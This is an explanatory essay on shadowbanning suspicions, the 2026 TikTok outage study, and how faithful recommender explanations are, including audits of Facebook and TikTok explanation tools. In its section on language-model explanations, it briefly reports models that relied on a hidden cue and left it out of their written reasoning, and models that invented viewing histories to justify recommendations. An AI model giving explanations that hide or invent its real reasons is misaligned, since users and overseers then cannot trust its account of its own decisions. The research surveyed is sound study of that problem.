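Many authors in this position suspect shadowbanning, which usually means that a platform has hidden their posts or reduced their reach without telling them. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that in a 2022 national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), 9.2% of American social media users believed this had happened to them in the past year. They most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%), according to CDT's *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*. The belief was disproportionately common among men, Republicans, Hispanic people and people who are not cisgender. The survey could not check how many of the respondents were right.

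Gabriel Nicholas, who did this research for CDT, also conducted two dozen interviews with people who thought platforms had shadowbanned them or who worked with such people. In an extract published by The Living Library, he writes that users repeatedly described feeling "targeted, by a sort of mysterious cabal".

Intent may come to mind so easily because people prefer deliberate acts as explanations. In a psychology experiment that Miller describes, participants read about an accident caused by ice on a road. Some read that a person had made the ice deliberately, some that a person had spilled water by mistake, and some that the water came from a storm. They rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. This wasn't an error, because the participants had been told what happened, but an author whose post fails doesn't know the cause and may prefer a deliberate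 one without any evidence for it. Eslami's participants did something similar when they blamed missing posts on their friends' decisions.

At least four causes can produce the same silence:

| Cause | Whose posts it affects | What a predicted probability can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: few of the people who saw the post reacted | Only this one, this time | That silence was always possible |
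| Ranking: the model expected little engagement | Posts the model treats as similar | Part of it, but there is a separate prediction for every viewer |
| A rule: the platform restricted the post or account | Others that fall under the rule | Something, if an estimate above a cut-off triggered the restriction |
| A fault: the service broke down | Posts of every kind | Nothing |

Users can't easily tell whether few people saw their post or many saw it without reacting, because they see only the reactions. *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks*, an early study of Facebook, compared survey answers with logs of who saw the posts of 222,000 users in one month. People estimated their audience at only 27% of its true size, and the likes and comments on a post were a poor guide to how many had seen it. A user who complains that "nobody saw my post" may therefore have had many readers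 who didn't react.

An invented example shows how much an author can infer from a post that gets no likes. Suppose each post normally reaches 200 people, and each of them has a 1% chance of liking it. Posts will average two likes, but 13% will get none. If the platform secretly halves the audience to 100, 37% will get none, so a post with no likes is 2.7 times as likely with a restriction as without one. An author who initially thought there was a 5% chance of a restriction should raise that to about 13% after one such post, and to just over 50% after three in a row. Even then, the missing likes are only evidence of a smaller audience, and the author can't tell from them whether a rule, the ranking model or a holiday weekend made it smaller.

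### TikTok in January 2026

On 22 January 2026 an American-led group of investors took over TikTok's business in the United States. The group included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users reported that the app was suppressing videos about immigration raids, about the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and about Alex Pretti, a protester whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. Many concluded that the new owners were censoring them. TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre.

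In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics compared political posts with posts that contained words such as "recipe" and "oscar". Their analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). The number of new posts on every topic fell almost to zero on 25 January, when the outage began, and posts about the raids and the Minneapolis shootings recovered within about a day. Views fell and then began to recover in the same way. Several National Football League videos also reportedly showed zero views (Reason, 2026).

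The users had compared their posts with their own earlier ones. Both the takeover and the outage happened between the earlier and later posts, so that comparison could not separate their effects. Recipe posts were a better comparison because the outage would affect them and political censorship would not. An individual author could hardly have made that comparison because it required data on other people's posts.

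The result makes broad political censorship unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller interventions. TikTok could have restricted a few posts without visibly changing the totals, or restricted posts critical of Trump while promoting favorable ones that used the same words. The researchers also had no access to private messages, where some users found they could not send the word "Epstein". The broadcaster NPR tested this and found that the app blocked the word for some people and not others (Michigan Public, 2026). TikTok said it was still looking for the cause.

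TikTok also said it had not changed its algorithm. Guinaudeau told NPR that the company can say "just about anything" about such changes because outsiders cannot verify it. He and his co-authors still think false accusations do harm. If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company has one less reason to avoid favouring it. The researchers call this effect the "Suspect's Dividend".

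### Denials and what users know

Kelley Cotter examines what happens when platforms dismiss such suspicions in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), whose title comes from a remark by the head of Instagram. She interviewed 17 influencers and studied posts, blogs and videos about the dispute. She argues that because people assume a platform knows the truth about its own algorithm, its denial can make users doubt what they have learned from experience and make their criticism seem less credible, an effect she calls "black box gaslighting". She also considers the platform's account partial and sees value in users' understanding.

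Part of the dispute is over what "shadowbanning" means. According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*, platforms generally deny shadowbanning in the word's 2001 sense, but users now mean demotion by an algorithm, which most platforms admit to. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) prefers the term "reduction", partly out of concern that talk of shadowbanning helps platforms dodge the criticism. A company can truthfully say it makes no one invisible, and an author whose reach it has halved may conclude that nothing happened.

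Platforms can reply that they have disclosed the practice of reducing the reach of some posts. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes Meta's policy of "reducing the spread of problematic content that does not violate our policies", and TikTok states that it makes some videos ineligible for its main feed. When users complain about particular cases, platforms have attributed them to technical glitches, unengaging posts or chance. Platforms also don't tell users about some restrictions, to prevent gaming. In *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, Nicholas accepts this reason for hiding restrictions from people who try to exploit the system, but says that platforms don't seem to hide them only from those people.

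A published policy doesn't tell an author whether the platform applied it to a particular post, so the reply only partly answers Cotter's argument. But her interviews can show only how influencers experienced the denials, not how often the influencers were right. *Platform gaslighting* extends the argument to Meta and TikTok, using 36 sets of interviews and six public statements by the companies. It describes cases in which platforms contradicted evidence and research as well as users' experience. In January 2026, though, the available data supported TikTok's technical explanation. An author who is told "It was a glitch" can't tell whether the explanation is true or an evasion.

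Samuel Mayworm studied marginalised users who believed that platforms had suppressed their posts. In the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, Mayworm recommends that platforms validate users' experiences instead of denying that they suppress content. This is good advice if platforms separate what users experienced from what users think caused it. TikTok's users were right that their view counts had collapsed, and the company could confirm that without agreeing that it had censored them.

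Even confirmation of a restriction may not be enough. Instagram's Account Status page tells users whether their posts break the recommendation guidelines, which would keep those posts from people who don't follow them. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed pole dancers, who were among the first to report shadowbanning, and found that the page reported violations but did little to help them post differently or get a decision reversed. The rules affect this group unusually often, but its answers suggest that users who ask why nobody saw a post are also asking how to stop it happening again.

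A useful answer would first tell the author how many people saw the post, how that compares with their other posts, and whether any restriction applied and under which rule. Predictions matter mainly if no restriction applied and the post still reached few people. By then there may be thousands of predictions, one set for each person who might have seen the post, so the author would need a summary such as "we expected fewer replies to this than to your usual posts". The author would probably then ask what about the post lowered the estimate.

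## How explanations are computed and whether they are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the model's output, and plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a platform might tell the author of a failed post, "Your followers respond more to photos," when the model gave the post low estimates because it contained a link. The author may believe this explanation even though it is unfaithful. Users can usually judge only plausibility, because checking faithfulness requires access to the model.

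An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Some film recommenders follow links in a database of facts from a user to a film the user has watched, then to an attribute of that film, and then to another film with the same attribute to recommend. One such route gives the explanation "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and so is *Dark Water*." This is faithful because the system did follow that route, but few people would find it a good reason.

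*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to explain the choices of a recommender like this. In the study, 216 people rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the text helped them understand why they were shown the film. Explanations based only on the actual route averaged 3.12. Explanations that the model wrote without access to the route or the user's viewing history averaged 3.63, the highest of the five versions. These were guesses, in which the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre.

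Length may account for some of the difference. The route-based explanations were the shortest, at about 28 words, and people tended to rate longer texts higher. Participants were also judging recommendations made to strangers, and they might have noticed an invented interest more easily if it had been attributed to them. Even so, a platform that chose its explanations by user ratings alone could easily end up with false ones.

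### Dividing a prediction between its causes

Many methods for computing explanations change what the model receives and record how its output moves. In an invented example, a model estimates a 13% chance that Maya will like a cooking video. It has two signals to go on. She often watches cooking videos, and her friend Ana liked this one. An engineer runs the model with and without each signal:

| Cooking history | Ana's like | Chance of a like |
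|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | 13% |

Together the two signals add 11 percentage points. The simplest way to divide these points between the signals is to remove one signal at a time. Without the history, the estimate falls from 13% to 4%, a loss of 9 points. Without Ana's like, it falls to 5%, a loss of 8. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 17, not 11. The history alone adds 3 points and Ana's like alone adds 2, so the other 6 appear only when both signals are present. Removing either signal removes all 6, so the method counts them twice.

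Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. The method adds the signals one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes:

Shapley value of a signal = average over all orders of (estimate just after adding it − estimate just before)

If the history comes first, it raises the estimate from 2% to 5%, or 3 points. If it comes second, the estimate rises from 4% to 13%, or 9 points. The average is 6 points. Ana's like adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, for an average of 5. The two averages add up to 11 points, the full rise from 2% to 13%, because each signal gets half of the 6 points that depend on both.

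Computing exact Shapley values takes four runs of the model for two signals and over a million for twenty, because each added signal doubles the number. SHAP, a popular family of programs based on these values, therefore relies on shortcuts and approximations for large models.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly in cases close to the one in question. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. Suppose the original counts fully, a copy with one signal missing counts half, and a copy with neither counts a quarter. The sum that fits best, in percentage points, is

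chance of a like ≈ −0.67 + 7 × (cooking history) + 6 × (Ana's like)

where each signal is 1 if present and 0 if absent. For Maya this gives 12.33%, close to the model's 13%. For someone with neither signal it gives −0.67%, which is impossible, but LIME tolerates larger errors further from the case it is explaining. The result also depends on how quickly the importance of the copies falls. If all four cases count equally, LIME gives 6 and 5 points, the same as the Shapley values. If the copy with neither signal counts for almost nothing, it gives 9 and 8, the same as removing one signal at a time.

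| Method | Cooking history | Ana's like | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one signal to neither | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| LIME, with the settings above | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Removing one signal from both | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The platform could tell Maya, "You often watch cooking videos and Ana liked this one, and neither would have counted nearly as much without the other." This is better than "Mostly because you watch cooking videos," which fits every row but would mislead her, because her history was worth only 3 points without Ana's like.

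If Maya wants to see fewer such videos, the removal figures are more useful, as in "Without Ana's like, we would have put the chance at 5% instead of 13%." The Shapley values wouldn't help her do this. Her history has a Shapley value of 6 points, but removing it lowers the estimate by 9 points if Ana's like is there and by 3 if it isn't. Shapley values suit an engineer who wants to compare signals over many predictions without counting anything twice.

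### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result, such as "If you hadn't watched cooking videos, you would have seen something else." Whether this is true depends on the something else. Suppose the feed ranks videos only by the chance of a like, and the cooking video has one rival for the top place:

| Rival's chance of a like | Smallest change that puts the rival first |
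|---|---|
| 10% | Remove either signal |
| 4.5% | Remove the cooking history |
| 3% | Remove both signals |

The model's estimates for the cooking video are the same in all three cases, but the correct counterfactual explanation is different in each.

Counterfactuals suit the contrastive questions people tend to ask. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to score each item in a user's history by how much it helps one recommendation outrank another. Their program deletes the highest-scoring tenth of the history, then the top two tenths, and so on until the order reverses. In their example, a recommender ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user, and deleting *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reverses the order.

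Most real cases took more deletions. Varasteh and colleagues tested two recommenders on data about films, music and Pinterest. Their main method could reverse the order for 77% to 92% of users, deleting 7 to 24 items on average. A smaller set might sometimes have worked, because the program tests only sets chosen using its scores. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for pushing the top film out of a user's top five. Seven methods deleted 10 to 21 films on average, excluding cases that needed more than 50. At most 7% of the successful cases needed fewer than three deletions.

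"Because you watched *Alien*" will therefore rarely be a valid counterfactual explanation, since the platform would usually make the same recommendation without *Alien*. A list of 21 films would be valid, but few users would want to read it.

Some accurate counterfactuals are unhelpful. Varasteh and colleagues suspect that users would get little from hearing that their recommendations would be different if they had never watched *Star Wars* and *Titanic*. When they excluded the most popular 15% of items from explanations, the share of users for whom they could find an explanation fell from 93% to 81% with one film recommender, and from 87% to 24% with one music recommender.

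### Attribution to training data

Deleting an item from Maya's history changes the model's current input but not what it learned from other people. In the earlier three-video example, Lena's reaction to the science lesson affected the prediction for Maya even though it wasn't in her history. To trace this kind of cause, researchers ask how the prediction would differ if a record had been left out of training.

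Retraining the model without each record in turn would take far too long, so a technique called influence functions uses the existing model to estimate the effect of leaving a record out. It estimates how the model's internal numbers would have changed, and how that would have changed the prediction. A method called ACCENT uses these estimates to look for a set of the user's own past actions whose absence from the training data would have changed the recommendation.

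Researchers can check the estimates by deleting the records and retraining the model, but no platform could retrain its ranking model each time a user asked a question. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports such a check on models that make predictions from tables of data. The models were trained on artificial tasks, so the researchers knew where each training example came from. Examples whose origin matched the model's behaviour were not always the ones whose deletion changed it, though the two properties were related. A record can look like the obvious source of a prediction that the model would have made without it.

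### Paths from a user's actions to a post

All of these methods need access to the model or its training. *FAIRY* (Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2019) builds explanations only from what a user can see. It draws a graph in which the points are people, topics and posts, and the lines between them are actions such as following or upvoting. Any chain of lines from the user to a post is a possible explanation if every action in it happened before the user saw the post. For example, if a user called Alice is puzzled by a post about making bombs, one possible explanation is that her friend Bob is a friend of Charlie, who follows chemistry, and the post is tagged "chemistry".

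Thousands or even millions of chains can lead to a single post, so FAIRY ranks them. Twenty users of Quora, a question-and-answer site, and twenty of Last.fm, a music site, took part in a two-month study and reported 2,410 items that had no obvious connection to them. They compared pairs of chains and chose the more relevant or more surprising one. A model learned from these choices which chains to put first.

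FAIRY therefore learns what users find plausible. Ghazimatin and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the chains as a stand-in for the platform's real reasons, which they don't try to recover. A chain is weak evidence of those reasons because the graph includes the site's whole tree of topics, which connects any user to any post, even one the platform picked at random. A chain can still remind Alice of something she did and could undo.

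### Looking for readable dimensions

*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that methods for explaining individual predictions typically don't show what the embeddings represent. Researchers try to find this out with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that rewrite an embedding as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuild the embedding from that list as closely as possible.

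*Opening the Black Box* (2025) sets out the calculation. For an embedding *x*,

*a* = the *K* largest entries of ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)), with every other entry set to zero

rebuilt embedding = *W*₂*a* + *b*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the tables of numbers *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the list of numbers *b* to make the rebuilt embedding as close as possible to *x*. Since only *K* entries can be active at once, each entry tends to represent one recognisable quality.

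The three-video example shows why this might work. In its second solution, the comic sketch was (0.5, 0.5), the tax guide (0.5, −0.5) and the funny science lesson (1, 0), and neither column measured only "funny" or only "informative". But the lesson's list is the sum of the other two, so all three can be built from two patterns, the sketch's and the tax guide's. Someone who saw that the lesson shares one pattern with the sketch and the other with the tax guide could label the patterns "funny" and "informative".

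The label is still a person's guess, and the rebuilt embedding rarely matches the original exactly. Even a well-labelled pattern explains Maya's prediction only if switching it off changes the prediction. Some researchers build the sparseness into the recommender itself, so that nobody has to translate the embeddings afterwards (for example, Vančura and Alves, 2026, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*).

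### Testing explanations by deletion

If an explanation names the real causes of a recommendation, deleting them should weaken the recommendation. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, ran this test on ten explanation methods and three kinds of recommender. They deleted the two, three or four past items that each method rated most responsible for a user's top recommendation, then checked whether that recommendation was still in the top five.

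The table gives some results for one of the recommenders, a neural network that compresses a user's history and predicts what else belongs in it. Lower figures are better.

| How the method picks past items | Films: still in top five, 2 deleted | Films: 4 deleted | Music: 2 deleted | Music: 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, simplified | 99.4% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| LIME | 98.5% | 93.8% | 89.7% | 79.1% |
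| Similarity to the recommended item | 97.6% | 90.6% | 83.4% | 67.1% |
| Influence functions | 92.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 56.0% |
| SPINRec, the researchers' own | 90.3% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 49.8% |

SPINRec gradually changes another user's history into the target user's and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each item along the way. It repeats this from several starting histories and keeps the explanation that scores best on a measure of faithfulness, which gives it an advantage in tests of faithfulness.

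Deleting the two films that an explanation method picked, even when the method was SPINRec, seldom pushed the top film out of the top five. Across all three recommenders and all ten methods, it stayed there at least 86% of the time. This is consistent with the long counterfactuals found by Cahlik and colleagues and by Varasteh and colleagues. If Maya has watched 40 cooking videos, deleting any two leaves 38 to support the same recommendation. The two that a method picks might still be the most influential, so it could be honest to tell her "partly because you watched these", but not to leave out "partly".

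The similarity method never consults the recommender, but it did better here than LIME and SHAP, which do. LIME beat it with another of the music recommenders, however. The SHAP figures are also weak evidence about exact Shapley values, because the researchers had to sort each history into ten clusters to make the calculation manageable. Still, a method's reputation is clearly a poor guide to how faithful it will be in a particular system.

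A deletion test can mislead because the edited input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A change in the output might then result from the unusual history rather than the missing item.

### Planted causes

Researchers can avoid such doubts by creating artificial data whose causes they choose, then checking whether a method finds those causes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that an explanation can be compared with two truths: what causes the outcomes in the data and what the model uses.

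Suppose researchers simulate users who like a cooking video only if a friend liked it. In the data, people whose friends like cooking videos also tend to watch a lot of them, so a model trained on it might learn to rely on viewing history. An explanation that names viewing history would be wrong about the users but faithful to the model. A test that marked it as an error would attribute the model's mistake to the explanation method. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with hand-built models, so researchers know what the model does as well as what is true in the data.

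*AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which no method performed best in every condition. The comparison used tables of data rather than social media feeds. A method that finds two causes planted in the data may still fail when there are thousands of overlapping ones, so this kind of test is better for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones.

### When methods disagree

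An easier check is to run several methods and see whether they agree, which they often don't. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work, and it found no principled way that practitioners resolved them. The study also compared six methods on four datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that comparison found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the causes in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

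*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities, not because of error. The cooking example supports this, since its methods explained totals ranging from 5 to 17 points without anyone having made a mistake.

Each of those methods ranked the history above Ana's like, but a different baseline can change that ranking. The baseline is the case with which a method compares the prediction, and so far it has been a person with neither signal. If the platform instead compares Maya with someone who watches just as many cooking videos but isn't friends with Ana, the history explains none of the difference and Ana's like explains all 8 points. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also warns that a relevant feature can look irrelevant with another baseline.

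Choosing a baseline means choosing the "rather than what?" in a contrastive question. A platform should therefore choose a baseline that matches the question instead of using the software's default.

Neither agreement nor disagreement between explanation methods proves much. Two methods with the same blind spot will agree on a false cause. It is more worrying when a single method with fixed settings ranks the factors differently each time it runs, because the explanation then depends partly on chance.

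### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn the results of any of these methods into a readable sentence, but it can write an equally readable one without any results. How faithful the sentence can be depends on the information the language model receives.

Cahlik and colleagues gave language models the long lists of films that their counterfactual methods had deleted from a user's history, along with a sample of the films that remained. For up to 20 films from each group, they supplied only the year and genres, and they asked for a short summary. One result was "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s". They estimated that summaries from the most informative combination of methods fitted about 50% of the deleted films and 28% of the films that remained.

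Individual summaries could do worse. One, "Comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", fitted 25% of the deleted films and 45% of those that remained, so it described the wrong part of the user's history. Cahlik and colleagues conclude that such summaries stay grounded in the counterfactuals, but this seems too strong. Deleting the films changed the recommendation, but these scores don't show whether removing the films that fit the summary would also change it.

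In other systems the language model has no access to the ranking model. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 facts about a shopper and a grocery item, such as the number of days since the last purchase. They asked the models to estimate how likely the shopper was to buy the item again and to name the three facts that mattered most. To test whether those facts also mattered to ranking models trained separately on the same data, the researchers replaced the three facts with typical values and measured how much a ranking model's suggestions got worse.

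The results varied widely. The table shows the drop in the share of a ranking model's top three suggestions that shoppers bought.

| Who chose the three facts | Retailer's private data | Public grocery data (Dunnhumby) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.5 points | −1.5 points |
| SHAP | 12.2 points | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 points | 0.0 points |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 14.0 points | −1.5 points |

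With the revised prompt, GPT-4o chose slightly better than SHAP on the private data. On the public data, its choices were no better than random, and the suggestions improved a little without them. Each test covered only 100 shoppers, so the small differences may be noise.

In a check of 3,599 explanations for another grocery dataset, almost all the numbers that GPT-4o mentioned matched the shopper's records. A shopper who read "You bought this in four of your last six orders" could confirm it from their order history, but that would not show that the ranking model had used this fact. A false reason is probably hardest for users to catch when the facts in it are true.

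Other generated explanations make claims about products that users' reviews don't support. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) examined six systems that write reasons for recommending Amazon products. On average, users' reviews supported only 4% to 33% of the systems' statements. The systems still scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so developers who relied on that measure would have seen little wrong. *Rank, Don't Generate* (Guigue, 2026) proposes choosing statements from existing reviews instead of writing new ones. This should prevent made-up claims about a product, but even a true claim may not be the reason the system recommended it.

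None of these figures measures how often a live feed would give users reasons that its ranking model did not use. Finding out would require testing each stated reason on the model itself. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes a partial check: replace one place in a person's history with a place that someone else visited, then generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the history.

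A platform also cannot rely on another language model to check the explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate the same kinds of explanation as their human participants. On average, the models rated the route-based explanations 2.61 and the invented ones 3.55, preferring the invented ones by a wider margin than people did.

Sometimes the language model is itself the recommender. This removes the problem of access, but the model's explanations may still be unfaithful. In *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write its reasons before it names an item, whereas most systems add them afterwards. Reasons written first can influence the choice, but they may not. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a 2026 paper on language models as judges, recounts experiments by Turpin and others in which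 models used a hidden cue to answer a question and left it out of their written reasoning.

Language models' explanations of their own decisions can contain real information about how the models decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict what it would do in a slightly different case. The explanations improved the predictions, but for the best models they corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

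If Maya asked the Grok chatbot why post B was at the top of her feed, it would have to guess, as GPT-4o did in the grocery study, unless X gave it the numbers behind the ranking. This is true even though X adapted its ranking model from Grok. Newer language models may guess better than GPT-4o did.

Cao and colleagues recommend using the ranking model to order the items, a separate test to establish which facts affect the ranking, and a language model only to put those facts into words. They add that their experiments don't show that a language model does this last step better than a fixed template. For example, a template with two blanks could produce "You often watch cooking videos and Ana liked this one".

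## What platforms tell users and what it does to them

Platforms already explain their feeds with short templates. A label above a post may read "Because you follow Ana" or "Popular near you", and a menu beside an ad may include "Why am I seeing this ad?" Settings and help pages explain ranking in general at greater length. Meta, for example, lists the features behind Instagram's predictions. Researchers have checked some of these explanations against what the platforms do, and have tested in separate experiments how people react to them.

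### What users see and where they find it

*Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025, *New Media & Society*) surveyed 515 adult social media users in the United States about the explanations they found in their own feeds. Respondents sent in screenshots and descriptions, most of which referred to the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or the fact that somebody had paid for the post. Many respondents criticised the algorithms and wanted platforms to reveal more. But people can only report explanations they have noticed, so the survey is a poor guide to those that users must open a menu to see.

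For *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) went through the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded "cues", which are on-screen elements that disclose, explain or let the user act on a decision about ranking, advertising or content rules. They found 210 cues, or 74 after merging those with the same wording and route. For each one they noted its form (where it appears and how many steps it takes to reach), its content (the claim and whether the user can check it) and what the user can do in response.

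| Decision the cue concerns | Cues | Visible beside the item | Links to a history, log or archive | Offers a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Content rules | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| **All** | 210 | 18% | 14% | 5% |

About half of the cues were in a menu or information panel, typically two steps away. Those in the settings were typically four steps away, and those on policy pages five. Guo and Wei call this pattern "compliance by displacement", meaning that a platform can technically provide an explanation but put it where few people will see it. Ranking, which affects every post in Maya's feed, does worst on every measure except the right to contest an ad, which nobody gets. Advertising does better partly because platforms have had longer to build labels and public archives for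 it.

The percentages count interface elements, so a label that Maya sees fifty times a day counts the same as a policy page she will never open. They do not mean that 9% of recommended posts come with a visible reason. Apps also differ by region, device and account, and Guo and Wei treat their counts as a snapshot. They did not test whether any of the cues were true.

### Facebook's ad explanations in 2018

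Such a test is easiest to run in advertising, because anyone can buy an ad. Buyers know which audience they asked for and can compare it with what the platform tells the people who see the ad.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) studied how Facebook explains to users why they see an ad. They asked co-workers and relatives to install a browser extension, which collected 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 people. They then ran 135 small ad campaigns of their own, targeting the same people through attributes that Facebook had assigned to them. Of these campaigns, 96 reached at least one person with the extension.

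An ad on Facebook reaches a user through three decisions. Facebook infers attributes about the user, such as an interest in electronic music. The advertiser then chooses which attributes its audience should have. Finally, Facebook runs an auction among all the ads that could fill the space. The "Why am I seeing this?" button covered only the advertiser's choice, so even a perfect answer would have left out why this ad beat the others.

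The answers were far from perfect. A typical one first gave "one reason" for the ad, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. It then continued, "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad," and mentioned age, gender and location.

In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted users who had two or three attributes at once. Facebook never showed more than one of these attributes in its explanation, although every recipient had them all. The choice seemed to follow a rule. When two attributes were of the same type, Facebook always showed the more common one, so a campaign aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced an explanation about video games. When the types differed, Facebook chose demographic attributes first, then interests, then the advertiser's own list of contacts, and then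 behaviour.

This rule favours the least informative reason. Andreou and colleagues give the example of an ad targeted using two attributes, one that 90% of users have and one that 1% have. A recipient learns much more from the rare one about why they got the ad. The rule also makes it easy for a dishonest advertiser to hide the targeting of a sensitive attribute by adding a second one that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device (2 billion people). Facebook may then show only the common one.

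The real audience for an ad could be very narrow. In 2017, according to an article in Stuff, an advertiser could have targeted the 3,100 Idaho residents on Facebook who had a long-distance partner and were considering a minivan. Under the rule, Facebook's explanation to them would probably have mentioned their relationship status but not the minivan.

Some explanations also pointed to reasons that did not exist. In 65 campaigns, the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people where the recipient was. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook wrote only that there "may" be such a reason. They doubt that Facebook did this deliberately, and suspect that its software filled an empty field with the user's current location.

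Facebook's explanations were vaguest where users had most reason to be curious. Advertisers could select people by income or net worth using data from outside companies such as Acxiom, but Facebook told the people who saw the ads only that the audience was based on data from Acxiom. When an advertiser uploaded a customer list, Facebook did not tell users whether it had matched them by email address or phone number.

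The 35 participants were acquaintances of the researchers, not a representative sample of Facebook's users, so the results should not be read as rates for Facebook as a whole. They can still show that an explanation is incomplete, because a single campaign with a known audience is enough to prove that. In response to concern about dishonest advertisers, Facebook said it tries to catch them when it reviews ads before publication, Quartz reported. Even if the review works, a person who receives an approved ad still learns only one of the reasons for it.

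### Ads whose audience a model chose

Facebook's ad explanations in 2018 left out targeting criteria that advertisers had specified. Meta has since encouraged advertisers to specify no criteria and let its models choose the audience, through a product called Advantage+. The models rely on people's past purchases and browsing, and on how similar users responded to ads.

For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. They looked closely at local ads, such as those for a property or an event in a particular town, because the right explanation for these should be easy to guess. They expected Meta to mention the place or something the user had done. For 67% of the local ads, Meta gave only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. Its explanations included an interest for 17% of the local ads and an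 activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website, for 16%.

Castleman and Korolova conclude that most of these explanations are not faithful. Whether that is right depends on whose decision the explanation is about. If a dentist in Denver set the audience to all American adults and let Meta's model find the people in Denver, then "this dentist wants to reach adults in the United States" accurately describes the dentist's choice. But it omits the model's selection, which put the ad in front of Maya. The researchers could not tell which ads had used Advantage+, so this automated targeting is a likely but unconfirmed cause of such explanations.

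The problem has therefore changed since 2018, when Facebook could have fixed its explanations by printing the whole list of attributes. When a model picks the audience from behaviour, there may be no such list, just as the model behind a feed has no named reasons. Meta would have to compute an explanation from the model, but its explanation page was built to report advertisers' choices.

### False reasons on TikTok

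TikTok offers a similar button for ordinary videos. When announcing it, the company wrote that it ranks videos by "a combination of factors based on your activity on our app", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. The blog considers the tool a limited step and its wording as restricted as that of existing ad explanations.

Nobody outside TikTok can look up why it showed a video, the way Andreou and colleagues could for their own ads. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, instead used sock puppets, which are automated accounts whose every action the researchers control. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), some accounts liked, shared or followed, and others did none of these. Mousavi and colleagues then compared each of TikTok's explanations with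 what the account had done and with information about the video.

TikTok's explanations failed in two ways. Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation, so Maya could not use them to learn why she got one video rather than another. Other reasons were false. TikTok told one account "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it received, although that account had never commented on anything.

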